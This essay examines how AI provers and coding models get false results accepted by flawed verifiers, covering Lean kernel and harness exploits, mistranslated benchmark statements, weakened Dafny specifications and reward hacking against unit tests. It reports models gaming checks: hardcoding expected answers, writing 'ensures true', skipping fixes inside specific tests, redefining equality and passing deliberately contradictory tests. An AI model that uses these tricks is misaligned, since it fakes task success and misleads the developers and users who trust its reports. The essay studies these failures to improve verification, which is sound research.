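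Checking each answer several times can reduce q if the verifier's errors are independent from one check to the next. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves a result about majority votes over independent checks of the same answer, but warns that it doesn't cover sampling new answers, which is search. Sampling more answers leaves q unchanged and creates more opportunities for a false accept.

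However, errors are often not independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. According to the paper, voting lowers the ceiling if it multiplies false accepts by a larger factor than right accepts. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. Lean's kernel is an extreme case because it is deterministic, so rerunning it on the same false proof always gives the same verdict. Only a different check, such as a second kernel, can help.

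The result that N drops out applies to verifiers that accept or reject. Many systems instead generate N outputs and return the one with the highest score. N then matters even for a single problem, because the winning score tends to rise with N. Whether that helps depends on how many of the highest-scoring outputs are correct. For difficult prompts, where good responses are rare, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives that the chance of a false accept increases with N.

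### What training does to p and q

So far p and q have been fixed properties of a model and a verifier. Reinforcement learning changes both.

Many training methods maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exact optimum for a single problem in isolation. The optimal model's probability for each output is the original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

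If the reward is 1 for an accept and 0 for a rejection, every accepted output gains the same factor, exp(1/β), whether it is right or wrong. The ratio q/p therefore stays the same, as it did under repeated sampling.

The harm again occurs on problems where p is near zero. With β = 0.1, the factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000. On one of the solvable problems from the earlier example, training raises the share of accepted outputs from 10% to nearly 100%, and still only one accept in a thousand is false. On an unsolvable problem, training raises q from 0.0001 to 0.69, so a false accept that would have taken thousands of attempts before training now occurs on most attempts. The factor thus has much the same effect as the search budget N.

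Actual training can depart from this ideal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that maximising expected reward by itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. The penalty may also fail when the model can't represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with toy language models that choose each symbol based only on the one before it. With a weak penalty, the verifier accepted 99.6% of the trained models' outputs, but the models had narrowed to a few outputs and were far from the ideal distribution. If a prover narrows in this way, the ratio q/p may change, and the few remaining outputs could be right or false.

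### Why reusable tricks spread

A larger departure arises because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. A prover might face 10,000 hard theorems and, on each attempt at any of them, have one chance in 10,000 of writing a real proof and the same chance of using a trick that works on all of them. If it tries every theorem once, it should find about one real proof and use the trick about once. Both receive the same reward, but rewarding the real proof mainly helps with that theorem, while rewarding the trick makes the prover more likely to use it on all 10,000. The trick's share of the accepts then grows each round, and q rises even on theorems where the trick has not yet appeared.

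Provers also learn methods from real proofs that carry over to other theorems, or they would never improve. A trick has the advantage when it applies more widely than any honest method and is easier to learn, as was the case with DeepSeek's `apply?` exploit.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested how such habits spread by adding loopholes to a correct checker. They trained two small language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One altered checker accepted any output containing a chosen word, and another accepted answers close enough to the right one. For comparison, they also flipped some verdicts at random.

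The random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, delayed learning but hardly changed final performance. The built-in leaks did more damage. With the checker that accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer passed by about the fiftieth training step. Nearly all outputs then received the full reward, so the models had little left to learn from and stopped improving.

How much accuracy fell depended on which word the checker rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports 85.6% accuracy after training with a correct checker, 64.3% when the checker rewarded "Certainly", and 0.6% when it rewarded "python". In the "Certainly" case, the model added the word and mostly still did the arithmetic correctly. In the "python" case, it learned to write something that looked like a program but was never run, followed by an arbitrary number.

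The error rate at the start of training poorly predicted these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues saw complete collapse even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. The drop in accuracy instead tracked how often the untrained model happened to use the trigger, multiplied by how much using it improved the reward. Models did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time, because it didn't improve the reward enough. The experiments used small models and artificial leaks, so they can't show how often provers reach a trigger in Lean, but they do show how quickly its use can spread once a model has reached one.

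A model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) helps explain why random and repeatable errors have such different effects. It treats training as competition between recurring types of answer, similar to natural selection. The outcome depends on J, the rate at which the verifier accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, because the verifier rejects each type of wrong answer more often than right ones. If J is zero, neither right nor wrong answers have an advantage.

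This selection does not remove a repeatable leak. Averaged over all wrong proofs, Lean's J is very close to 1. But Lean always accepts proofs that use a working exploit, just as it always accepts correct proofs. J between these two types is therefore zero, and training does not favor the correct ones. A proof checker makes few errors, but because it is deterministic, nearly all of them are repeatable, and a model can learn them.

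### Why shallow flaws come first

A model can learn to exploit a leak only if one of its samples reaches it. For example, GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, samples a group of outputs for one problem. Each output's credit is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier rejects the entire group, every reward equals the average, so all credits are zero and the group provides no gradient for adjusting the model.

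A single false accept, however, has a large effect. If one output in a group of 16 gets through, its credit is the square root of 15, or about 3.9. If eight get through, each receives a credit of 1. Rare accepts on hard problems therefore have the most influence per output, and they are also the most likely to be false. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, but a lone accept still receives 0.94, compared with 0.5 for each of the eight. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves, under mild assumptions, that GRPO settles at a higher success rate than the starting model. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof works for any yes-or-no reward, so "success" includes false accepts.

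The number of unusual choices an exploit needs helps explain why provers in training have exploited flaws in the harness and front end, while the known kernel exploits came from people working with models. Suppose a prover makes each such choice with probability 1 in 100. A flaw that takes one choice has a leak rate of 1%, so a million samples will hit it about 10,000 times. A flaw that takes five has a leak rate of one in ten billion, so a million samples have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it even once. The prover also gets no reward for getting four of the five choices right.

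The numbers are made up, but the cases fit the pattern. LongCat-Flash-Prover invented an axiom, which takes one line. DeepSeek's trick combined two ordinary pieces of Lean that a prover might write while trying to prove something. The Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram and a carefully placed ill-typed term, and an honest proof attempt is unlikely to contain either.

The calculation assumes that the prover varies its proofs roughly at random. A model that can read Lean's source code and look for missing checks doesn't have to guess all five choices by luck. Some models already have part of this ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol helped Patrick Hulin find a kernel bug. If developers train such a model on accepted proofs, it may soon be able to find deep flaws.

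### An audit of accepted proofs

*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) provides counts for testing this account. It compares plain sampling with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which directs more attempts to the branches that have earned the most reward. In this version, one copy of the prover suggests the next step of a plan in plain English, a second rates the suggestion, and a third writes complete Lean proofs based on the plan. The share of these proofs that the harness accepts becomes part of the branch's reward. The models were not trained at any point in the comparison.

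The harness accepted a proof if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang then ran `#print axioms` on every accepted proof and discarded those that depended on `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. These are the results for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on the 659 problems of PutnamBench:

| Search | Attempts per problem | Accepted | Valid after the audit | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
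| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 | 43% |

"Valid" means only that `sorryAx` was absent. The audit would not detect a bug in the kernel or a faulty problem statement.

The false proofs used the `apply?` habit already known from DeepSeek's own evaluation. One looks like an ordinary proof by induction, but its main step ends in a list of fallback tactics, with `apply?` among the last. Vamshi and Yang attribute the leak to the bug in Lean 4.9.0, but they used Lean 4.15.0, where `#print axioms` did find the theorem and named the axiom. The harness may have only searched the source text for the word `sorry`, which doesn't have to appear in a proof that uses `apply?`. If so, the habit the prover learned by exploiting one leak also worked on a different one.

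The results of plain sampling roughly matched the formulas. Raising the budget from 32 to 128 attempts added five accepted problems, four of which were false accepts. The prover had apparently already solved nearly all the problems it could, so the extra attempts mostly added chances for a false accept.

But the increase is too small to fit a constant q. If every problem had the same leak rate, four times as many attempts should have produced about 16 false accepts, but there were only 8. The trick probably works easily on some problems and hardly ever on others. Results from miniF2F support this. The prover left more than 50 of the benchmark's 244 problems unsolved after 256 attempts of plain sampling, and at PutnamBench's leak rate two or three of those should have ended in a false accept in each run. The audit found none. It also found none on two sets of physics problems, and Vamshi and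 Yang attribute that to the prover's unfamiliarity with formal physics.

Tree search produced more false accepts than plain sampling at both budgets, but Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute this to the search procedure. They do suggest that it could increase the number of false proofs from a model that already produces them. Their caution is justified, because the PutnamBench figures come from a single run and the counts are small. At 128 attempts, tree search also increased valid and false proofs by almost the same factor, with valid proofs rising from 10 to 25 and false proofs from 8 to 19. This would happen if the search made the prover better at getting any proof accepted, without favouring the exploit. The reward could in principle direct attempts towards branches where the exploit had worked, but these numbers don't show that it did.

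The audit found no proofs from the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, that depended on `sorryAx`. The paper reports no PutnamBench scores for Kimina-Prover, so only Goedel-Prover can be compared with DeepSeek's prover on that benchmark. Goedel-Prover ran on the same problems, with the same version of Lean and the same harness. Using tree search with 128 attempts, it solved 36 problems, and all 36 proofs passed the audit. The audit cut DeepSeek's count from 44 to 25, which put it behind Goedel-Prover instead of ahead.

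Stroebl and colleagues classed proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer, in a 2024 paper. That can still be a fair description of a kernel that works as intended. The harness in this audit ran the same kernel, yet between 31% and 44% of the problems it counted as solved by one of the provers had not been solved.

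## Can a correct proof still be the wrong answer?

Most of the false accepts described so far came from a flaw in Lean or in the harness. Even if developers fixed every such flaw, a correct proof could still answer the wrong question. The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the exercise or research question it was translated from. The difference between what people told a verifier to check and what they wanted is called the specification gap.

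### Two exercises that changed in translation

FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems stated in Lean, includes an exercise about a sequence of whole numbers. For every positive n, the terms a_d for all divisors d of n add up to 2^n. For n = 6, a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_6 = 64. The task is to prove that n always divides a_n. For example, 6 divides a_6, which is 54.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, point out that the Lean version does not exclude n = 0. Its hypothesis is `∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n`, and Lean's natural numbers start at 0. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2^0 is 1. The hypothesis therefore requires 0 = 1, so no sequence satisfies it.

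A prover can set n to 0 and derive the contradiction in a couple of lines, without any number theory. The same lines would prove that n never divides a_n. The kernel correctly accepts either proof, because a theorem about all sequences with an impossible property is vacuously true. `#print axioms` would show nothing unusual. Comparator would accept the proof too, since it compares the solution with a challenge file that contains the same mistake. Adding the condition 0 < n restores the intended exercise.

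Another FormalMath problem fails in the opposite way. It defines M as the numbers a² + 1 and N as the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole a and b, and asks how the two sets are related. M consists of 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. N contains all of these and also 1, so M is a proper subset of N. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 1 − 4 is 0, which changes N:

| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
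|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In the Lean version, N is missing both 1 and 2, so it is a proper subset of M, and the theorem the prover is given is false. No prover can prove it correctly, so any accepted proof must have come through a leak.

Lean's library also defines division by zero as zero, so that users can write a fraction without first proving that the denominator is not zero. Conventions like this are consistent and convenient, but a translator who forgets one can change a theorem without getting an error message.

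Other translations drop part of the problem. In a 1983 Olympiad problem, contestants had to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal. Several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. A proof of the inequality alone is correct and useful, but it leaves out the equality cases.

### How often the statement is wrong

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover-72B. DeepSeek first released 439 solutions, and the difference of one fits the earlier report that it removed the solution using the `apply?` trick. All 635 passed at the kernel level when the audit allowed the axioms that express trust in Lean's compiler. Without those axioms, eleven Kimina proofs failed because they used `native_decide`.

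The audit also checked whether DeepSeek's formal statements matched the English problems, and scored 15.2% of the items from miniF2F's test half as misaligned. This number needs more caution than the kernel result because it comes from SBERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A pair of texts counts as misaligned if its score falls below a chosen cutoff.

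Such a score mostly reflects topic and vocabulary. Adding 0 < n to the divisor exercise turns an empty theorem into the intended one, but it changes only a few characters and would probably barely change the vector. A faithful translation in unfamiliar notation may look very different from the English. Yang and colleagues note that their rate is within 1.2 percentage points of one that human experts found in another study. This is mildly reassuring about the total but not about individual items, because two methods that each flag 15 problems out of 100 might flag the same 15 or have none in common.

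Closer audits of the statements find larger problems in some benchmarks. *Ground False* used Lean checks, a language-model judge and human review to examine 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises. It found that 104 were false and another 100 were not false but did not match the exercise, so 56% were unfaithful. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60.0%, and *Ground False* attributes most of that variation to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark.

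Fully automatic checks find far fewer errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a set of them on 13 versions of five benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases the checks also produced a certificate that Lean can verify, such as a counterexample to the theorem. For the original ProofNet, they certified errors in only five problems, although *Ground False* counted 104 false statements in a nearly identical set. The true number of errors is therefore probably much higher than the certified number.

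More than half of the 398 come from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover. Rute had warned in May 2025 that some of ProverBench's theorems were false or vacuously true. The later audit certified 208 issues in the set, but it classified 199 of them as unsound axioms and only five as counterexamples. An unsound axiom is a serious flaw in a benchmark because a prover can simply cite it, but it differs from a mistranslation.

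ProverBench also includes a problem that was already wrong in English, so no improvement to the Lean translation could fix it. According to the problem, the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy satisfy x + u√3 = (2 + √3)^n, where u = y − 2x. But x = 0 and y = 1 solve the equation and give √3 on the left, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The formula has x and u swapped.

These errors can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and tested two provers on the original and corrected versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model solved three of the corrected versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Pass rates fell when other researchers repaired ProofNet statements that were too weak. A benchmark with both kinds of error can give a plausible score because their effects partly cancel out.

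### Open problems

A faulty formal statement is harder to notice for an open problem than for a textbook exercise, because there is no known solution to compare a suspicious proof with. Harmonic's prover Aristotle has worked from faulty statements of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version of problem 480 had the condition m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and according to John Baez, Aristotle exploited the error to find a trivial proof.

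Problem 124 is less clear. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a Lean version without human help, and the news spread quickly. The formal statement came from Google DeepMind, which maintains Formal Conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. In a forum thread on the result, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suspected a fault in the statement and wanted an expert to check it before anyone got excited.

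Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős really did pose. But Erdős had posed two versions, and this was the easier one. The proof did not appear to settle anything about the harder version from the original 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem when he repeated it in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao, who also thought Erdős had left out a key condition, an omission that made the problem follow from a known result.

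Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe problem 124 as a misformalisation. Bloom's account is more precise and suggests that what Erdős wrote down differed from what he had in mind, so even a perfectly faithful translation into Lean would have preserved the mismatch. Aristotle found a real proof that answers a real question, so "exploit" is too strong a word here, though it fits problem 480.

The correctness of such statements matters more as AI solves more open problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, and people or AI systems have since solved 17 of them. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), another forum thread, Jason Rute recommends trusted challenge files for open problems but warns that these files could also contain mistranslations. Elliot Glazer considers the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis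 safe because so many people have examined it. But Timothy Chow points out that the average referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version of an ordinary lemma in a preprint matches the text.

Careful translation is also slow. The Liquid Tensor Experiment was a project to verify a difficult modern theorem in Lean. Expert mathematicians needed a month just to state the key intermediate result (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). Nobody can spend this much effort on each of the 80 million statements in AlphaProof's training data.

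### A learned judge inside the formal pipeline

Developers who need many formal statements usually have a language model translate them from natural language, and often have another model check the translations. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, the translator writes several Lean versions of each problem. Lean checks that they compile, and a "model-based semantic filter" discards those that seem to change the problem's meaning. If none passes both checks, the translator uses their feedback to revise its best attempt until one passes. The translator is then searching against a learned judge, even though Lean's kernel will later check every proof.

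Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how well language models detect mistranslations, using 92 problems with known labels and asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for wrong definitions and only 0.15 for statements that encode the problem incorrectly. Newer models may do better, but a filter with these error rates would discard many good statements and still let some bad ones through.

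The proof search then makes the remaining errors more common among the results. Suppose 5% of the statements that pass the filter are vacuous, and the prover solves all of these but only 10% of the faithful ones. From 1,000 statements it gets 50 vacuous proofs and 95 meaningful ones, so about a third of its successes prove nothing of interest. LongCat's pipeline also gives the prover several formal versions of the same problem, which increases the chance that at least one is easy to prove only because it misstates the problem.

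The harm from a mistranslated theorem depends on how it is used. A prover that trains on it still learns from a valid proof, unless the proof mainly teaches the prover to look for contradictory hypotheses. The harm is greater for the translator, because training on statements that wrongly passed the filter teaches it to repeat the mistake. It is greatest for a user who asks a question in English and receives a proof of something else.

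*From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) claims that correct proofs often prove the wrong statement. Aristotle produced a verified proof for 97.6% of 823 analysis problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements were correct. One problem asked for a proof that certain weights can balance any whole number in exactly one way, but Aristotle proved only that they can balance it. The post promotes igorrivin's own translation service and doesn't explain how the statements were graded, so the exact rate is uncertain.

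There is also evidence that models don't usually choose bad translations to make proofs easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems to translate and prove in Lean. The models wrote the axioms themselves, so they could have chosen ones that made the proof easy. When a single model wrote the translation and proof together, the study found no evidence that it did this systematically. But the study only evaluated the models, and a model trained on accepted proofs would have a stronger incentive to make the statement easy.

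### Verified software

The same gap appears when people use proofs to verify programs. In the programming language Dafny, a `requires` clause states what must be true before a piece of code runs, and an `ensures` clause states what must be true afterwards. Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the `ensures` clause on every input the `requires` clause allows.

A model that may edit the specification clauses can make verification easier by writing `ensures true`, which any result satisfies, or by requiring that an input array be empty. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny versions of ordinary programming exercises, using a harness that prevented this by comparing the clauses with the originals. The harness also rejected commands that switch off verification. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. On 265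 held-out exercises, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581, so between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification by the end.

But Tan found that the model often exploited clauses that had been weak from the start. The specification for an exercise about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least zero, so Dafny correctly verified the model's program, which returned 0. In another exercise, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. That program gives the right result, so it wouldn't harm a user, but rewarding it teaches the model little about programming.

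Tan based this diagnosis on five exercises whose outputs the system had logged, so nobody knows how much of the overall improvement came from weak specifications. His remedy again relied on a learned judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which scored each task in a larger collection for difficulty, how faithful its specification was and how much of the solution it gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including 196 of 677 from the original source. In a new run on the filtered tasks, the best held-out reward was 0.247. Since the filter also removed easy tasks, the lower reward doesn't measure how much the first model had cheated.

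The problem is harder when a model writes both the program and its specification, because the harness has no original to compare with. A specification for sorting might require only that the output be in order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. People who verify software have long known about this difficulty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, whose developers had to revise its formal specifications extensively to match the behaviour they intended.

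### Proofs about the physical world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from programs to what AI systems do in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tan's supervisor Max Tegmark, propose a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable proof that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification.

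A proof checker could make the third part very reliable, but the proof would still depend on the world model and the specification. If the world model leaves out a way for the system to cause harm, or the specification leaves out a type of harm, the proof can be correct and the system still dangerous.

Andrew Dickson argues against such guarantees in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. He also doubts that anyone could measure the starting conditions accurately enough, even with such rules. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists. Dickson therefore thinks people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI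 threats in the near term.

Supporters can reply that the framework doesn't need a complete model of the world. The intended guarantees are quantitative and may be limits on the probability of harm, and the world model can be deliberately pessimistic. An engineer can prove that a bridge design withstands any wind up to a certain speed without predicting the wind. This is a good answer for narrow systems with well-understood physics, such as machine controllers. It is much weaker for threats such as engineered viruses or the manipulation of people, because nobody knows how to write a pessimistic model that covers every danger and still permits useful actions.

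Even if Dickson's objection is right, the proposal still has the advantage of requiring developers to write down their assumptions, so other people can look for mistakes in them. But the record in mathematics suggests that reviewers would miss some. ProofNet exercises are usually only a sentence or two long and concern objects with exact definitions, yet more than half of the Lean versions failed to match them.

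## What should be expected when models are trained against unit tests?

Even a test suite without bugs accepts some wrong programs, because it covers only the cases someone wrote down. A model in training may find those programs.

### Three tests for a leap year

Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. A leap year must be divisible by 4, and if it is divisible by 100, it must also be divisible by 400. The suite's three tests check that the function returns True for 2024 and False for 2023 and 1900. In the table, `%` gives the remainder of a division.

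| Body of the function | Passes all three tests? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| `return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)` | Yes | Yes |
| `return year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0` | Yes | No, it gets 2000 wrong |
| `return year == 2024` | Yes | No, it gets every other leap year wrong |

The second program contains an honest mistake by someone who forgot the 400-year rule. The third stores the expected answers, and it is the shortest of the three.

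A fourth test, for the year 2000, would catch both wrong programs. But the third program could pass again by storing one more number, and it could do the same for each of a hundred more tests. However long the suite gets, changing a correct program's answer for an untested year produces a wrong program that still passes.

In Lean, a programmer could state that the function agrees with the calendar rule for every year. If Lean is sound, no proof of this exists for the second or third program, so even an unlimited search would not find one. With a test suite, wrong programs that pass exist from the start, and a search can find them.

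False accepts should appear at smaller search budgets than in Lean, because an honest mistake takes no unusual choices and storing the answers takes only one or two. They should also make up a larger share of accepted programs as tasks get harder, because a correct program becomes less likely while storing three answers takes no more effort for a hard function than for an easy one. To store answers deliberately, however, the model must learn what the tests expect, either by reading them or from repeated verdicts.

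### How few attempts it takes

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, a model has to fix a reported bug, and the project's tests decide whether it succeeded. For each of 49 tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write up to three patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the project's own fix and counted it only if the two behaved differently on some input. The tests accepted such a patch on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). One of these patches checked which function had called it and skipped the fix inside two particular tests.

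A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks, averaged over three runs. The tests were the same, so the change in success rate comes entirely from the attacker. Not all of these patches are clearly wrong, because two good fixes can behave differently on inputs that nobody cares about. On 21.8% of tasks, the behavior differed on an input that the bug report describes.

These rates are far above the share of problems on which Vamshi and Yang's audit found false Lean proofs, but Rajan told the models to cheat, while the prover had no such instruction. A better comparison comes from SWE-smith, a public set of 5,016 coding sessions that its creators kept because the patches passed the tests, and then used to train another model. Rajan checked 873 patches that differed from the reference fix, and a language model judged 60 of them, or 6.9%, to be wrong. Two reviews by different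 models put the rate between 6.4% and 10.5%, but no person labelled any of the cases. One wrong patch checked for the random seeds used by the tests and returned answers from a table.

The 6.9% is well above the rate of false proofs among DeepSeek's released miniF2F solutions. But false proofs made up a far larger share of what Vamshi and Yang's leaky harness accepted on PutnamBench, so a badly checked proof can be less reliable than a tested program. One Lean command exposed those proofs, whereas Rajan needed a reference fix, new test inputs and a model's judgement for each patch.

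In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for leaks before any training by fuzzing, or feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote faulty checkers for mathematics answers, for commands in the data format JSON and for small programs, and compared them with stricter versions. The faulty code checker accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 when it no longer treated printed text as a correct result, and none after Ray added hidden tests. A simple search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics and in 98 of 100 on JSON commands.

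Those numbers are weak evidence about the checkers developers use, because Ray built the faults in and chose the wrong answers to match them. The method is still useful, since it runs on an ordinary computer in plain Python. Ray also tried it on math-verify, an existing open-source checker, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that the stricter version rejected. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as false accepts depends on the format the developers require.

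### Do harder tasks produce more false accepts?

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the direction. A good rule might be that trains with a red car go east. The verifier, like a test suite, only checked whether the rule gave the right direction for the listed trains. A model could therefore pass by writing "train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east" and so on.

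To detect this, Helff and colleagues checked each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A real rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. Across all models, they found 40 such lists in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. Most came from one small model, GPT-5 Nano. The last two columns are calculated from their published results, with 250 tasks in each tier:

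| Difficulty | GPT-5 Nano: real rules | GPT-5 Nano: lists of names | False share of its accepted answers | False share for the full GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% of tasks | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Easy | 74% | 37 | 17% | 0% |
| Medium | 12% | 147 | 83% | 2% |
| Hard | 3% | 184 | 96% | 1% |

GPT-5 Nano behaved almost as predicted. When it could no longer find rules, it passed by listing names, and nearly all its accepted answers on hard tasks were false. The full GPT-5 still found a rule for half of the hard tasks and almost never used a list, though listing would have been just as easy. Both models faced the same verifier, so what matters is how hard a task is for the model attempting it.

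More computing also produced more false accepts. GPT-5 Mini wrote no lists at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle setting and more than 80 at the highest. But the number of real rules it found on the medium and hard tasks together also rose, from about 180 at the middle setting to about 295 at the highest, so most of the extra accepts were correct.

*SpecBench* (2026) measured the gap between passing the tests and doing the task properly in long coding projects. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation, but it may matter because the number of ways that parts of a program can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. More capable models had smaller gaps. For example, GPT-5 had a smaller gap than GPT-5 Nano.

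*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. In one version, if the correct output is 2, the altered test might require 3. Another version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer. Models are instructed to put the description first, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. A program can pass only by violating the description, so every program that passes is a false accept.

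GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one test was altered, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On one-function contest problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%. Some passes may have resulted from misunderstandings. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a bad test as "backward compatibility", and it is unclear whether that was the real reason. A verifier that turns passes into rewards gives the same reward whatever the reason for the pass.

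Within the SWE-bench tasks, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. This goes against the prediction about difficulty, although the difference between contest problems and SWE-bench seems to support it. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a complicated codebase even to cheat in it. The assumption that cheating takes the same effort on every task is therefore wrong for real software, although it holds for the trains. ImpossibleBench shows that cheating can become harder on harder tasks, but it can't show whether harder tasks raise the share of accepted programs that are false, because the chance of an honest pass is zero at every level of difficulty.

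How much false accepts can distort a measurement became clear when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored runs in which the model exploited a bug in the test environment or broke the task's rules:

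| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its outputs were the same. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which suggests that cheating was common on the tasks that were hardest to solve honestly. METR evaluated a finished model, so the results can't show how much of the cheating came from training against tests.

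### Running on the same machine as the tests

With Comparator, Lean's kernel only reads the proof, but a test suite has to run the program it is checking. If the program and the tests share a machine, the program may be able to change the test, the comparison or the reported result. The trusted base then includes all the software that the program can reach.

Models can cheat on a test without editing it, for example by changing what counts as equal. One Django task in ImpossibleBench required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 returned a new kind of object that it had defined as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 counted the calls to its function and gave a different answer the second time. Write-protecting the test files would not have stopped either program.

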